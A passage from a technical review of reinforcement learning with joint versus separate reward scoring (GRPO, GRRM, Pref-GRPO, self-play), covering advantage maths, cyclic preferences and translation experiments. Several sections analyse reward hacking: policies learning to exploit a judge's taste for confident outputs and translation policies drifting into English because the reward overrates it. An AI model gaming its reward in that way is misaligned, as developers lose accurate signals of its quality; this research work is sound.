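| D | 0.703 | 1 | +0.0015 | +0.500 | +1.34 |

The win rates are 333 times as spread out, but the standardised advantages are identical. Pref-GRPO standardises its win rates in the same way, so wider spread cannot explain its results. The comparative judge must have changed the order of the images or the relative spacing of their rewards.

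The spacing between scores can matter a great deal. If the scores are 0.700, 0.701, 0.702 and 0.790, the standardised advantages are about −0.60, −0.58, −0.55 and +1.73. Win rates in the same order give −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, which makes the third image's advantage positive and reduces the top image's lead. This helps if the reward model has overrated the top image but hurts if that image really is much better. Niu and colleagues make a related case for ranks, arguing that reward model scores can range too widely. Ranks space the outputs evenly both in that case and when scores cluster, as Wang and colleagues describe.

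Wang and colleagues also tested the effect of score spacing directly by converting one reward model's separate scores into win rates. The conversion kept the images in the same order but still reduced the drift towards dark images, so at least some of the benefit didn't require a judge that compares images.

Without standardisation, the same win rates would produce an update 333 times as large as the raw scores would. A consistent judge spreads win rates from 0 to 1 even among nearly equal images, so using win rates can bring back the amplification that Dr. GRPO removes. Inconsistent verdicts reduce this amplification to some extent, but dividing by the standard deviation cancels the reduction. If a judge chose winners at random in a group of eight, the win rates would typically have a standard deviation of about 0.19, compared with 0.33 for a consistent order.

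### Reward variance and accuracy

The spread of rewards still matters for learning speed when it reflects real differences. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that the time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the average reward variance at the start of training. Reward variance is the average squared distance between an output's reward and the policy's mean reward for the prompt. Cutting V by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum time tenfold.

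The result holds however accurately the reward model ranks outputs. A model could rank every pair correctly but give nearly equal scores to the outputs that the policy is likely to produce. Razin and colleagues proved, for a simplified policy, that training with such a model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with a very inaccurate model can be fast if it strongly rewards one good output.

They tested this on a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, using a strong reward model as the gold standard and putting all rewards on a common scale. One reward model ranked outputs in the same order as the gold model but with compressed gaps between rewards, so it had 100% ranking accuracy and a variance of 0.111. Five ordinary reward models ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own outputs correctly, but had variances of 0.314 to 0.630. The gold reward rose much more slowly with the perfectly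 accurate model than with less accurate ones. Across the runs, the increase in gold reward after one epoch (one pass through the training prompts) had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own outputs. The second correlation is negative partly because the runs included the deliberately compressed model. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the increase best, with a correlation of 0.94.

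These runs used RLOO, which subtracts a baseline but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. GRPO does divide by it, so if a reward model has shrunk every gap in a group by the same factor, GRPO restores the advantages completely. The division enlarges small differences, both real and false, so its usefulness depends on how reliable the scores are.

Razin and colleagues did not compare joint with separate scoring, but their findings suggest that a joint scorer could speed up training by separating outputs to which an independent scorer gives nearly the same score. However, high variance is risky when the reward model is inaccurate. In another experiment, training with the highest-variance reward model raised that model's own reward the most, but this did not produce a larger gain in the gold reward because the model was inaccurate.

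*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) examines another weakness of ranking accuracy. The usual measure counts every wrongly ordered pair equally, although some mistakes do no harm in training and others help. Measures that account for this usually predicted the trained policy's performance better, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

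## What training favours when each score depends on the rest of the group

A joint scorer affects what GRPO reinforces as well as how accurate the scores are. When one output can raise or lower the scores of the others, GRPO also reinforces or discourages it for that effect. Gao and colleagues proved that GRPO's usual guarantee fails with such scores and worked out what the algorithm trains the policy to do instead.

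### An output's effect on its group

When the policy samples G outputs for one prompt, output k receives a reward r_k that may depend on the whole group. Gao and colleagues define two quantities for any output y. Its own value, own(y), is its expected reward, averaged over the other outputs that might appear in its group. Its externality, ext(y), is the expected total reward of the other G − 1 outputs when y is among them. Under independent scoring, ext(y) is the same for every y, because y cannot change another output's score. It can differ between outputs when they are scored jointly. For example, a strong translation might expose an error in a weaker one and lower the weaker one's score.

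Apart from a constant that affects only the step size, the average GRPO update is

average over y of [own(y) + α · ext(y)] × ∇log π(y), with α = −1/(G − 1).

Here ∇log π(y) is the change to the policy's parameters that makes y more likely. The result is exact for the version of GRPO that subtracts the group mean and does not divide by the standard deviation. The proof takes four steps:

1. Subtracting the group mean from r_k gives (G − 1)/G times the result of subtracting the average reward of the other outputs.
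2. The update multiplies this difference by ∇log π(y_k) and averages over groups. The r_k part contributes own(y_k).
3. The other rewards contribute their expected total given y_k, which is ext(y_k), divided by G − 1 and with a minus sign.
4. If the other rewards do not depend on y_k, that total is a constant. A constant times ∇log π averages to zero because the policy's probabilities always sum to one. If they do depend on y_k, the term remains.

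Raising the group's average reward would require α to be +1, because changing one output affects the other outputs' rewards as well as its own. GRPO gives the effect on the others the opposite sign, so training favours outputs that lower the others' scores. Gao and colleagues call this a zero-sum tournament.

Their alternative, Team-GRPO, sets α to +1. It credits each output with G times the change it makes to the group's mean reward. When the reward comes from pairwise measurements, the algorithm can reuse those measurements. A judge that scores the whole group together has to run G more times, leaving out a different output each time.

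The paper mainly studies rewards for diversity. In a group of two, if the answers earn a bonus for differing from each other, both receive the same bonus, so GRPO cancels it by subtracting the group's mean reward. The bonus keeps a third of its intended weight in groups of four and three-sevenths in groups of eight.

The theory's predictions closely matched the results of real training. In 12 runs with a 9-billion-parameter model that chose among four options, the final probabilities differed from the predicted ones by at most 0.018 in total. In another experiment, the model had to reproduce the spread of answers that people in different countries gave to survey questions. With groups of two, GRPO raised the squared error from 0.20 to 0.49, while Team-GRPO lowered it to 0.08.

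### From diversity rewards to joint quality scores

None of these experiments used a judge that scores quality jointly, so applying the result to GRRM and similar models is an inference, though the identity holds for any reward that treats the other outputs symmetrically.

Suppose a group contains three correct translations that score 8 and a flawed one that scores 7. The mean is 7.75, so the flawed translation has an advantage of −0.75. Now suppose the flawed translation includes a wrong figure, stated so confidently that the judge lowers the other three scores to 6. The mean falls to 6.25 and the flawed translation's advantage rises to +0.75, although its score is still 7. The same mechanism helps when a good translation exposes real errors in the others, so whether it is useful depends on how well the judge compares translations.

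Team-GRPO is not an obvious remedy here because it would maximise the group's average score, which means little if the judge uses a different scale for each group. Gao and colleagues also derive a formula for α = 0, which compares an output's score with the scores the others receive when judged without it. With a joint quality scorer, this would remove the gain from lowering other outputs' scores, but it would require G extra judge calls.

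A scorer whose results depend on the order of the outputs, such as the discriminative scorer from *You Only Judge Once*, breaks the symmetry assumption. If the order is random, the identity still holds on average over orders. Within a single group, however, the incentive to lower other outputs' scores depends on position, and there is no such incentive for the last output.

### Win rates always average one half

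Each pair in a group produces one win, or two half-wins if the judge declares a tie. The group's win rates therefore sum to G/2, and their average is always 0.5, however much the policy improves.

This also simplifies the identity. If the rewards sum to a constant C, then ext(y) = C − own(y), and

own(y) + α · ext(y) = (1 − α) · own(y) + αC.

The constant αC does not affect the update. With α = −1/(G − 1), GRPO multiplies the win-rate signal by G/(G − 1), which is 2 for groups of two, 4/3 for groups of four and 8/7 for groups of eight. With α = +1, the multiplier is zero, so Team-GRPO would give every output zero advantage. Training on win rates therefore works only because GRPO does not maximise the average reward.

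If the win rate is the only reward, the multiplier just makes the steps larger, so Gao and colleagues consider the win rate in Pref-GRPO harmless on its own. The multiplier matters when developers add another reward. In groups of two, a win rate added to an ordinary correctness mark would count twice as much as they intended.

Pref-GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which the identity leaves out. When the judge's verdicts put the outputs in a consistent order with no ties, all groups of the same size have the same standard deviation, so the division again changes only the step size.

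### A flat curve can hide an exploit

The average win rate within a group stays at 0.5 whether the policy improves, stalls or collapses, so it cannot show the rise in reward that usually accompanies over-optimisation.

Suppose a judge picks a confident output over an equally good plain one 70% of the time, and a share x of the policy's outputs is confident. A confident output then has an expected win rate of 0.7 − 0.2x against a random output from the same policy, and a plain one has 0.5 − 0.2x.

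| Share of confident outputs | Win rate of a confident output | Win rate of a plain output | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.50 |

Confidence still adds 0.2 however common it becomes, so training keeps reinforcing it until almost every output is confident. The judge might then prefer the most confident of these, and the policy would learn to exaggerate further. A comparison can always produce another winner, whereas an independent scorer with a maximum of 10 stops rewarding exaggeration once the outputs reach that maximum. This saturation loses useful training signal, but it can also limit how far an exploit goes.

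GRRM's scores do not have a fixed sum, and Yang and colleagues report that the scores rose gradually during policy training. However, GRRM adapts its scale to each group. A higher average could mean that the translations are better, that they have become more alike, or that the policy has learned to produce translations that GRRM overrates.

A developer therefore needs evaluation from outside the training loop, such as human readers, a benchmark or a different judge. Comparing new outputs with saved outputs from the starting policy gives a win rate that can rise, but if the training judge makes that comparison, it will reward the same exploit it rewarded during training.

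### The best of a bad group

GRRM's developers concede that it may score the best translation in a poor group highly, but GRPO causes part of this problem with any scorer. If a judge scores four bad translations separately and gives them 2, 1, 1 and 1, the best still gets an advantage of +0.75 because the group's mean is only 1.25.

A ranking without ties gives four useless translations the same rewards as four excellent ones, so the policy learns to imitate the least bad of the four, or merely the most fluent. An independent judge can instead give all four a zero, in which case the policy learns nothing from them and the developer can see from the low scores that the group is bad.

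Because each score depends on the rest of the group, joint scoring is limited in how well it can correct an exploit that has already spread. Policies that Yang and colleagues trained on some separate scores tended to answer in English when the prompt asked for another language. If a share p of such a policy's translations is in the right language and the outputs are independent, a group of four has none in the right language with probability (1 − p)⁴.

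| Share in the right language | All four right | Mixed group | All four wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 34% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 6% | 88% | 6% |
| 10% | under 0.1% | 34% | 66% |
| 1% | under 0.1% | 4% | 96% |

When a group includes translations in both the right and the wrong language, the judge can clearly see the difference, and GRPO can reinforce the ones in the right language. If every translation is in the wrong language, GRPO cancels any penalty that applies equally to the whole group, so training can only favour one wrong-language translation over another. Joint scoring can therefore correct the exploit only while some groups still contain a translation in the right language.

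Larger groups help only while the policy still sometimes uses the right language. If each output has a 10% chance of doing so, a group of eight is entirely wrong 43% of the time, compared with 66% for a group of four. The same limit applies to an independent scorer under GRPO, so either kind of reward model has to penalise the exploit before the policy stops using the right language altogether.

Developers can restore an absolute standard with a separate check. In *Prioritizing the Best* (2026), a method for training models to reason about images, a verifier first checks the answers and the judge then ranks only those that pass. In translation, a language-identification program could first reject outputs that aren't in the target language. Such checks catch only faults that a program can recognise, so they miss many of the qualities that developers use a reward model to judge.

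Niu and colleagues point out that relative rewards can also give a valid answer a negative advantage because it ranks low in a strong group. If four correct answers receive rank rewards of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, the lower two fall below the mean of 0.5, and GRPO makes both less likely. Niu and colleagues prevent most of this damage by letting a correct answer's advantage fall no lower than −0.001.

### Cyclic preferences

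Ordinary reinforcement learning follows an objective, so sufficiently small updates cannot lead the model back to where it started, even if the reward is wrong. But Gao and colleagues proved that GRPO's update need not follow any objective when the reward comes from pairwise comparisons.

If an update follows an objective, making output B more common changes the push towards A by the same amount as making A more common changes the push towards B. But if A usually beats B, making B more common raises A's expected win rate, while making A more common lowers B's by the same amount. Updates based on win rates therefore can't follow an objective, except in special cases, such as when win probabilities depend linearly on differences between fixed scores.

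If one output beats every other, its expected win rate stays above 0.5, so training keeps favouring it whatever else is in the group. Problems arise when preferences are intransitive, meaning that they form a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors.

Suppose story style A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A. If 60% of the policy's stories use A and 20% use each of the others, the expected win rates are 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.7 for C. Training makes C more common. Once most stories use C, B wins most often, and once most use B, A wins most often. The policy can keep changing style without improving, while the average win rate stays at 0.5.

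Language-model judges do produce such cycles. In *Back to Blackwell*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) attribute them to inconsistent judgements on a single criterion and to merging several criteria into one verdict. Asking the judge about each criterion separately reduced the cycles but did not eliminate them.

A joint scorer that assigns each output a number cannot rank outputs in a cycle within one group, because numbers always have an order. But it could still rank A above B in one group, B above C in another and C above A in a third. Training over many groups would then expose the policy to cyclic preferences.

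*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) proves that repeated preference training can oscillate indefinitely when preferences are cyclic, updates are aggressive, and most of the compared outputs come from the current policy. Under some consistent preferences, the same update and sampling settings can make the policy collapse onto very few outputs. The proofs cover Identity Preference Optimization and Direct Preference Optimization, which learn directly from pairs, so they do not establish that GRPO behaves the same way. They are still relevant to GRPO because it normally draws its whole group from the current or a very recent policy.

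### The self-play defence of relative rewards

Cyclic preferences are also the best argument for relative rewards, because no set of separate scores can represent them. A scorer would have to put A above B, B above C and C above A. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, therefore dropped the separate scores and treated training as a game between two policies. If P(π beats π′) is the probability that the preference model favours an output from π over one from π′, they look for the policy

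π* = the π that maximises the minimum, over all π′, of P(π beats π′).

This policy is a Nash equilibrium, so neither player can gain by switching policies. It wins at least half its comparisons against any other policy.

Munos and colleagues illustrate the difference with three outputs and three types of people. Each type has one firm preference and is otherwise indifferent. Type 1 prefers output 2 to output 1, type 2 prefers output 1 to output 3, and type 3 prefers output 3 to output 2. If 30% of people are type 1 and 35% belong to each of the other types, a Bradley–Terry reward model scores output 1 slightly higher than the others, so a policy that maximises this score always produces output 1. The equilibrium policy instead produces outputs 1 and 2 with probability 35% each and output 3 with probability 30%. A small change in the population would shift these proportions slightly, but could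 switch the reward-maximising policy from one output to another.

Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) showed in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that training needs only one policy. Their method, Self-Play Preference Optimization, rewards each output with its win rate against other outputs from the same policy, which is essentially the reward that Pref-GRPO later used for images. They proved that suitable training against this reward approaches the equilibrium. When a true reward explains all the preferences, the equilibrium is the policy that maximises that reward.

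The main guarantee applies to the average of all the policies from training, not to the last one. In the example of the three story styles, the policy could cycle forever while its average over time approached one third for each style. A developer who kept only the final policy would get whichever style was common when training stopped.

Swamy and colleagues observed this in a simulated four-legged robot, using cyclic preferences about where it should end up around a circle. On average, its final positions covered the circle as the theory predicts, but during training it kept circling. The practical version of their algorithm returns the policy that performs best on separate validation data, so it too relies on evaluation outside the training reward.

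They tested the method on control tasks, not language models. In a small problem with three options and cyclic preferences, it found the equilibrium almost exactly, while training with a reward model typically settled on a single option. When they flipped some preferences at random, self-play matched reward-model training on some tasks but did noticeably worse on others. They suggest that learning a reward model averages out some of the noise.

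A KL penalty makes the equilibrium unique. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that the penalty curves each player's payoff, which rules out a second equilibrium. Ordinary self-play may still circle around the equilibrium. Munos and colleagues designed an algorithm, Nash-MD, whose last policy converges to it. Nash-MD compares new outputs with outputs from a mixture of the current policy and the fixed reference policy, which stops the opponent from changing as quickly as the policy. If τ is the strength of the KL penalty, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the policy after T steps is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). The proof assumes exact updates to a table of probabilities, not to a neural network.

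In a summarisation experiment judged by a Google language model, the best Nash-MD policy beat a policy trained with an ordinary reward model in 59.8% of comparisons, while plain self-play beat that same policy in 48.9%. Munos and colleagues caution that the experiment does not show that either approach is better, because the preference model and the reward model may have differed in quality.

GRPO already comes close to this game when it uses groups of two. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) showed in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that dividing by the standard deviation then turns any two unequal scores into advantages of +1 and −1. As a result, the part of the objective that depends on the reward matches the pairwise objective of Munos and colleagues, apart from constants. This happens even if the reward model scores each output separately, although separate scores still cannot represent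 a cycle of preferences.

The judge's preferences define the equilibrium, so it includes the judge's mistakes. If the judge picks confident outputs over equally good plain ones 70% of the time, the equilibrium is a policy that is always confident. Munos and colleagues suggest that training directly on preferences could avoid reward hacking, but their theory does not guarantee this. Self-play gives a meaningful target when no single score fits the preferences, but a policy can reach it by exploiting the judge.

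## Tests of ranking accuracy on fixed outputs

A quick way to check whether separate scores miss fine differences is to give a reward model outputs that people have ranked and count how many pairs it orders correctly. These tests don't train a policy, so the scores can't change the outputs. Joint scoring greatly improves the ranking accuracy of generative judges that write whole-number scores, but it helps much less with models that already give each output a decimal score.

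### GRRM against separate scorers

Yang and colleagues tested GRRM on seven sets of translations. One contains 512 Chinese–English groups held out from training and labelled by Gemini-2.5-Pro. Five come from the 2020 and 2022 rounds of WMT, an annual machine-translation competition, and have human scores. These five cover Chinese to English (twice), English to Chinese, English to German and English to Russian. The last is a challenge set of 396 pairs with idioms, slang and specialist terms.

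The tests use the same ranking accuracy measure that served as GRRM's training reward. Ties count as errors when two translations differ in quality, so a judge that gives both a 10 gets no credit for the pair, just as if it had reversed them.

The table shows accuracy in per cent. The last column averages the five human-rated sets and the challenge set.

| Scorer | Scoring | Human-rated sets | Challenge set | Average |
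|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | Separate | 57.2 | 51.3 | 56.2 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | Joint | 66.4 | 88.9 | 70.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | Separate | 52.6 | 47.2 | 51.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | Joint | 64.9 | 81.8 | 67.7 |
| Trained generative model | Separate | 50.6 | 38.4 | 48.6 |
| GRRM | Joint | 62.5 | 73.9 | 64.4 |
| Bradley–Terry model | Separate | 62.8 | 58.8 | 62.1 |
| CometKiwi-XXL | Separate | 62.8 | 46.7 | 60.2 |
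| Random scores | – | 39.1 | 44.7 | 40.0 |

Joint scoring raised Gemini's average from 56.17% to 70.11%. Gemini improved most on the challenge set, from 51.26% to 88.89%. But it also gained 9 points on the human-rated sets, where DeepSeek-R1 gained 12, so the benefit for these two large judges does not depend on the challenge set.

The researchers also trained a Bradley–Terry model, which scores each translation alone, from the same 7-billion-parameter base model as GRRM. Its accuracy averages 62.11% against GRRM's 64.38%, and the whole difference comes from the challenge set. On the human-rated sets, the two models are level overall. The Bradley–Terry model does better on English to Chinese, 66.49% against 62.12%, and slightly better on the 2020 set, while GRRM leads on the other three. CometKiwi-XXL, an established translation-quality metric that also scores one translation at a time, does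 just as well on the human-rated sets.

A model that reads translations one at a time can therefore still rank ordinary translations well. The Bradley–Terry model did benefit indirectly from comparisons, because its training pairs came from Gemini's joint assessments. The trained generative model instead learned from Gemini's separate scores, which are less accurate, so both poorer labels and separate scoring contribute to its 16-point deficit relative to GRRM.

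### Top scores and ties

Yang and colleagues also measured saturation, which they define as the share of translations that receive the maximum score. Across the seven sets, Gemini gave the maximum score to 28–64% of translations when it scored them separately and to 22–40% when it scored them jointly. For DeepSeek-R1, the range fell from 19–47% to 3–13%.

These rates count individual translations that received a 10, not ties within a group. A joint judge could reasonably give a 10 to only the best translation in each group, which would produce a saturation rate of 25% in groups of four and 50% in groups of two. Gemini's joint rates are therefore compatible with hardly any ties at the top. Its highest separate rate, 64%, implies some ties even in groups of two, because any rate above 50% means that both translations in at least some groups received a 10.

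Ties also explain how a capable judge can score close to random on the challenge set. Suppose a judge orders 51% of the pairs correctly, ties on 30% and reverses 19%. It orders 73% of the untied pairs correctly, but its ranking accuracy is 51%. Ranking accuracy counts ties and reversals as equally bad, although only reversals push the policy in the wrong direction. It can therefore make separate scoring by generative judges look more harmful to training than it is.

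### How the challenge set favours comparison

Yang and colleagues built each challenge pair in three steps:

1. A translation model produced four translations of a difficult sentence.
2. BLEURT, a metric that compares a translation with a human reference, picked the best of the four.
3. The researchers paired this translation with the expert human reference and counted the reference as the better one.

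Step 3 labels every pair by assumption, without rating each one. The assumption is reasonable for hard idioms but weaker for sentences that the model happened to translate well. It also means a tie is never the correct answer, so a judge loses a point whenever it gives both translations equal scores.

The pairing also gives a joint judge a hint. As with the two restaurant discounts, the judge can tell from a disagreement between the translations that something is wrong, and here the expert reference also supplies the correct answer. A separate scorer never gets this hint, and a joint scorer doesn't get it during policy training if all the translations in the group come from a policy that misunderstands the sentence.

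About half of GRRM's training groups also contained a human reference. The Bradley–Terry model was trained on the same groups and still reached only 58.84% accuracy, so familiarity with references can't explain all of GRRM's lead. The challenge set shows that a joint judge can use a good translation to identify a bad one when a group contains both, but it doesn't measure how often a policy's own groups contain both.

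The human-rated sets are also easier to rank than groups in training, though it is less obvious that they favour joint scoring. Translations picked at random often had nearly equal human scores, so the researchers required every group to include the highest-rated and lowest-rated translations of the sentence. In GRPO, all the outputs in a group come from one policy and may differ much less in quality.

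### Scorers that see one other translation

MT-Ranker and COMET-poly are translation metrics that take more than one translation as input but produce no written analysis. MT-Ranker picks the better of two translations, and Yang and colleagues combined these choices into a ranking with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. COMET-poly scores one translation using another as context. The researchers chose this second translation at random from the same group.

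On the challenge set, MT-Ranker reached 65.66% and COMET-poly 66.60%, above the Bradley–Terry model's 58.84% but well below GRRM's 73.93%. On the human-rated sets, however, MT-Ranker averaged 54.0% and COMET-poly 51.0%, well below the two discriminative models that score translations separately.

Yang and colleagues conclude that seeing another translation helps a scorer and that reasoning about the whole group helps further. The challenge results are consistent with this, but the scorers also differ in base model and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the separate effects of seeing another translation and reasoning about the group. The human-rated results show that seeing a second translation doesn't make up for a weaker scorer or an awkward way of combining its verdicts.

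### Picking the best of four translations

A reward model can also improve a policy's results without further training, by choosing among its outputs. Yang and colleagues sampled four translations per sentence, used GRRM to choose one, and scored the choices with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. For a policy that reasons before translating and had not yet gone through GRPO, the average score rose from 77.4 for a random sample to 82.5 for GRRM's choice. Choosing the translation to which the policy gave the highest probability produced an average of 77.9.

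For a policy that translates without reasoning, the translations GRRM ranked first scored 80.4. Beam search, a standard decoding method that keeps several partial translations and extends the most probable ones, scored 80.2 without a reward model. After GRPO training with GRRM, choosing among four samples added only 0.6 points for the reasoning policy and 1.2 for the non-reasoning policy. A trained policy's samples may be more alike, and it has already learned to produce translations that GRRM ranks highly.

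The test did not compare GRRM with a model that scores each translation separately and chooses from the same four, so it shows that GRRM's choices are useful, but not that joint scoring is the reason.

### Images and video

Yang and colleagues, who built the discriminative joint scorer, ran a more controlled comparison in *You Only Judge Once*. They trained joint and separate versions from the same base model on the same 73,000 examples, using the cross-entropy loss over the whole group for the joint version and the Bradley–Terry loss for the separate one. Neither version writes any text, so written reasoning can't explain a difference between them.

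The team tested them on six benchmarks. Four contain pairs of responses. The other two, which the team built for the paper, ask for the best of four, so random choice would be right 25% of the time:

- **MR²Bench-Image** has 240 questions about images. People ranked responses from eight models, and the test uses four of the eight.
- **MR²Bench-Video** has 495 questions about videos, with responses from 19 models. Its rankings come from about 94,000 pairwise judgements by 1,116 crowdworkers. Some of these formed cycles, so an algorithm removed about a fifth of the links in the combined preference graph to obtain a consistent order.

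On Molmo2-4B, the joint version averaged 64.8% and the separate one 54.0%. On a second base model, Qwen3-VL-4B, the averages were 65.1% and 63.0%, and each version scored higher on three of the six benchmarks.

| Benchmark (Qwen3-VL-4B) | Responses | Joint | Separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench | 2 | 63.6 | 67.4 |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 2 | 71.2 | 73.5 |
| MM-RLHF RewardBench | 2 | 84.7 | 88.8 |
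| VideoRewardBench | 2 | 64.9 | 58.1 |
| MR²Bench-Image | 4 | 58.8 | 49.6 |
| MR²Bench-Video | 4 | 47.5 | 40.6 |

Separate scoring was more accurate on all three pairwise image benchmarks. Joint scoring was more accurate on the pairwise video benchmark and both tests with four responses, by 7 to 9 points. Groups of four are closer to what GRPO uses, so the last two rows are the most relevant to training. But the difference was 11 points on one base model and 2 on the other, so a result from a single base model is weak evidence about joint scoring in general.

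The team also compared two ways of using generative judges on the groups of four. The judge either compared all six pairs and counted wins, or read all four responses at once and named the best. On the image benchmark, GPT-5 did almost equally well either way, at 87.1% and 87.5%. Reading all four at once raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-32B from 60.8% to 67.5%, but lowered that of InternVL3-78B from 65.0% to 52.1%. The largest drop, from 58.8% to 40.0%, was for R1-Reward, a generative reward model that normally compares two responses. A judge that handles pairs well may therefore need training, as GRRM did, before it can score a group in one call.

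### Whole numbers and decimals

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests a different kind of fine distinction, using 1,097 sets of four responses that differ in style, for example in how formal or detailed they are. For each response, a language model wrote a prompt that makes it the most suitable of the four. For instance, a request to define armed robbery for a legal document calls for a different response from a request to explain it to teenagers.

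Large language models again did better when they ranked the four responses together. DeepSeek-V3.2 ordered 52.5% of pairs correctly when it scored each response separately from 1 to 10, and 67.8% when it ranked them jointly. Qwen3-235B rose from 58.1% to 69.8%. Yet Skywork-Reward-V2, a discriminative model with 8 billion parameters that scores each response alone, reached 70.0%. It and Qwen3-235B each picked the best of the four about 49% of the time.

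Tests with smaller models suggest why. Qwen2.5-7B ordered 43.8% of pairs correctly when it wrote a separate whole-number score for each response, and 58.2% when it ranked them jointly. Its accuracy rose to 66.8% when Zhou and Li asked it a yes-or-no question about each response separately and used the probability it gave to "YES" as the score. The corresponding figures for Qwen3-8B were 45.0%, 57.8% and 67.1%. The question changed along with the score format, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of either. But the model could distinguish many responses that its whole-number scores had failed to separate, without seeing them side by side.

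Joint rankings were also less stable. Zhou and Li reworded each prompt twice and checked whether all three versions produced the same order. The order stayed the same 16% of the time for Qwen3-235B's joint rankings, compared with 40% for its separate scores and 58% for Skywork-Reward-V2. The software shuffled the responses before joint ranking, so some of this instability may come from their position rather than the wording. Either way, a policy trained on such rankings would receive noisier rewards.

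In Landesberg (2026), *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 different values and gave both responses the same score in 67% of pairs. Choosing the top-scored response captured 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought over random choice.

Landesberg then had GPT-5 compare pairs directly. On 7,000 matched pairs, ties fell from 60% to 4%, and the share of the possible improvement captured rose from 21% to 61%. Where separate scores had tied but the reference preferred one response, GPT-5 chose that response 79% of the time. This advantage disappeared in a smaller test that compared all six pairs among four responses. GPT-4.1-mini captured 26% of the possible improvement with separate scores and 12% with comparisons on 100 prompts, and GPT-5 captured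 80% and 69% on 40 prompts. The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens. These samples are too small to be conclusive, but they show that success on isolated pairs may not carry over to a group of responses.

Repeated scoring can also break ties. On 500 prompts, Landesberg averaged five separate scores per response, which cut ties for first place from 99% of prompts to 29%. Accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, so breaking ties is not enough unless the judge then ranks the best response first.

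Weak judges gain little from comparing responses. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 general-purpose models with at most 8 billion parameters on choosing the best of four responses. The models' average accuracy was 17.3% when they scored responses separately, 19.7% when they compared pairs and 21.0% when they ranked all four together, all below the 25% expected from random choice. The same models reached 34.5% with a method in which the model infers the instruction from each response alone, and the response is scored by how closely the inferred instruction matches the real one.

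### What fixed outputs cannot test

A policy in training produces more of whatever the reward model scores highly, including types of output that a benchmark rarely or never contains. For example, the translations in the WMT sets come from competition systems, which seldom answer in the wrong language, so a scorer that overrates such answers would lose almost no accuracy on these tests.

Rare errors matter for the same reason. Suppose a scorer overrates an odd phrase that appears in one of every 10,000 translations. The 512 held-out groups in the GRRM tests contain about 1,700 translations, so there is an 84% chance that the phrase appears in none of them. Yang and colleagues' main training run sampled about 1.2 million translations, so the phrase would appear about 120 times even if its frequency never changed. Each time, the inflated score would help make it more common.

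A reward model can also rank fixed outputs accurately and still have a weakness that affects common outputs. Liu and colleagues' pairwise judge was accurate but still led to severe reward hacking. In the GRRM study, the Bradley–Terry model ranked English-to-Chinese translations more accurately than GRRM did, but the policy that Yang and colleagues trained on the Bradley–Terry scores tended to answer in English when the task called for another language. Neither Zhou and Li nor Landesberg trained a policy, and both name this as a limit of their results.

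## The translation experiment: training against joint and separate scores

Yang and colleagues, who built GRRM, ran the most direct comparison of joint and separate scorers in policy training. They trained the same translation policy on four rewards and had an outside judge grade the results. The policy trained with GRRM improved the most. Two of the three policies trained on separate scores started answering in English when the prompt asked for another language. The third improved, so separate scoring alone can't explain the failures.

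### One policy and four rewards

The policy started as Qwen2.5-7B, the open-weight model on which GRRM is also based. The researchers first fine-tuned it on Chinese–English examples in which Gemini-2.5-Pro had analysed each sentence before translating it, so the policy learned to reason in writing before giving a translation. GRPO training then used about 150,000 examples in ten languages: Chinese, Dutch, English, French, German, Italian, Korean, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. The policy sampled four translations for each prompt, and one of these reward signals scored them:

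- **GRRM** reads all four translations together. It produced rewards 1.5 times as fast as a standard generative model that scores translations separately.
- **The separate generative scorer**, also built from Qwen2.5-7B, writes an assessment of one translation and then scores it.
- **The Bradley–Terry model**, from the same base model, gives one translation a decimal score without writing anything.
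- **BLEURT** compares one translation with a human reference translation.

The model card for the released policy, Hugging Face's *Qwen2.5 7B MT GRRM Optimized*, lists no KL penalty and no division by the standard deviation. With these training settings, an error in the reward can move the policy far from its starting point.

The researchers did add a stabiliser, because they found that standard GRPO could overreact to negative advantages and collapse midway through training. For each output i, it adds this term to the objective:

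γ × max(0, Aᵢ) × log π(yᵢ)

Here Aᵢ is the output's advantage, log π(yᵢ) is its log-probability averaged over its tokens, and γ, set to 0.1 in these runs, controls the strength of the term. The term is zero for below-average outputs. It makes above-average outputs more likely, even when GRPO's clipping rule would have blocked the update. This can steady training, but it doesn't protect against a bad reward, because the stabiliser also reinforces English answers if they score above average.

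The outside judge, gpt-oss-120b, graded each translation separately against a human reference. Yang and colleagues accept separate scoring here because the judge has a reference to compare with, and because they consider such scoring reliable for averages over a whole test set. The table shows the judge's average scores for translation from English into German, Spanish, French, Italian, Dutch, Portuguese and Russian.

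| Reward | Translations read together | Uses a human reference | Judge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before GRPO) | – | – | 65.71 |
| GRRM | 4 | No | 83.86 |
| BLEURT | 1 | Yes | 82.00 |
| Bradley–Terry model | 1 | No | 64.93 |
| Separate generative scorer | 1 | No | 8.15 |

### Answering in English

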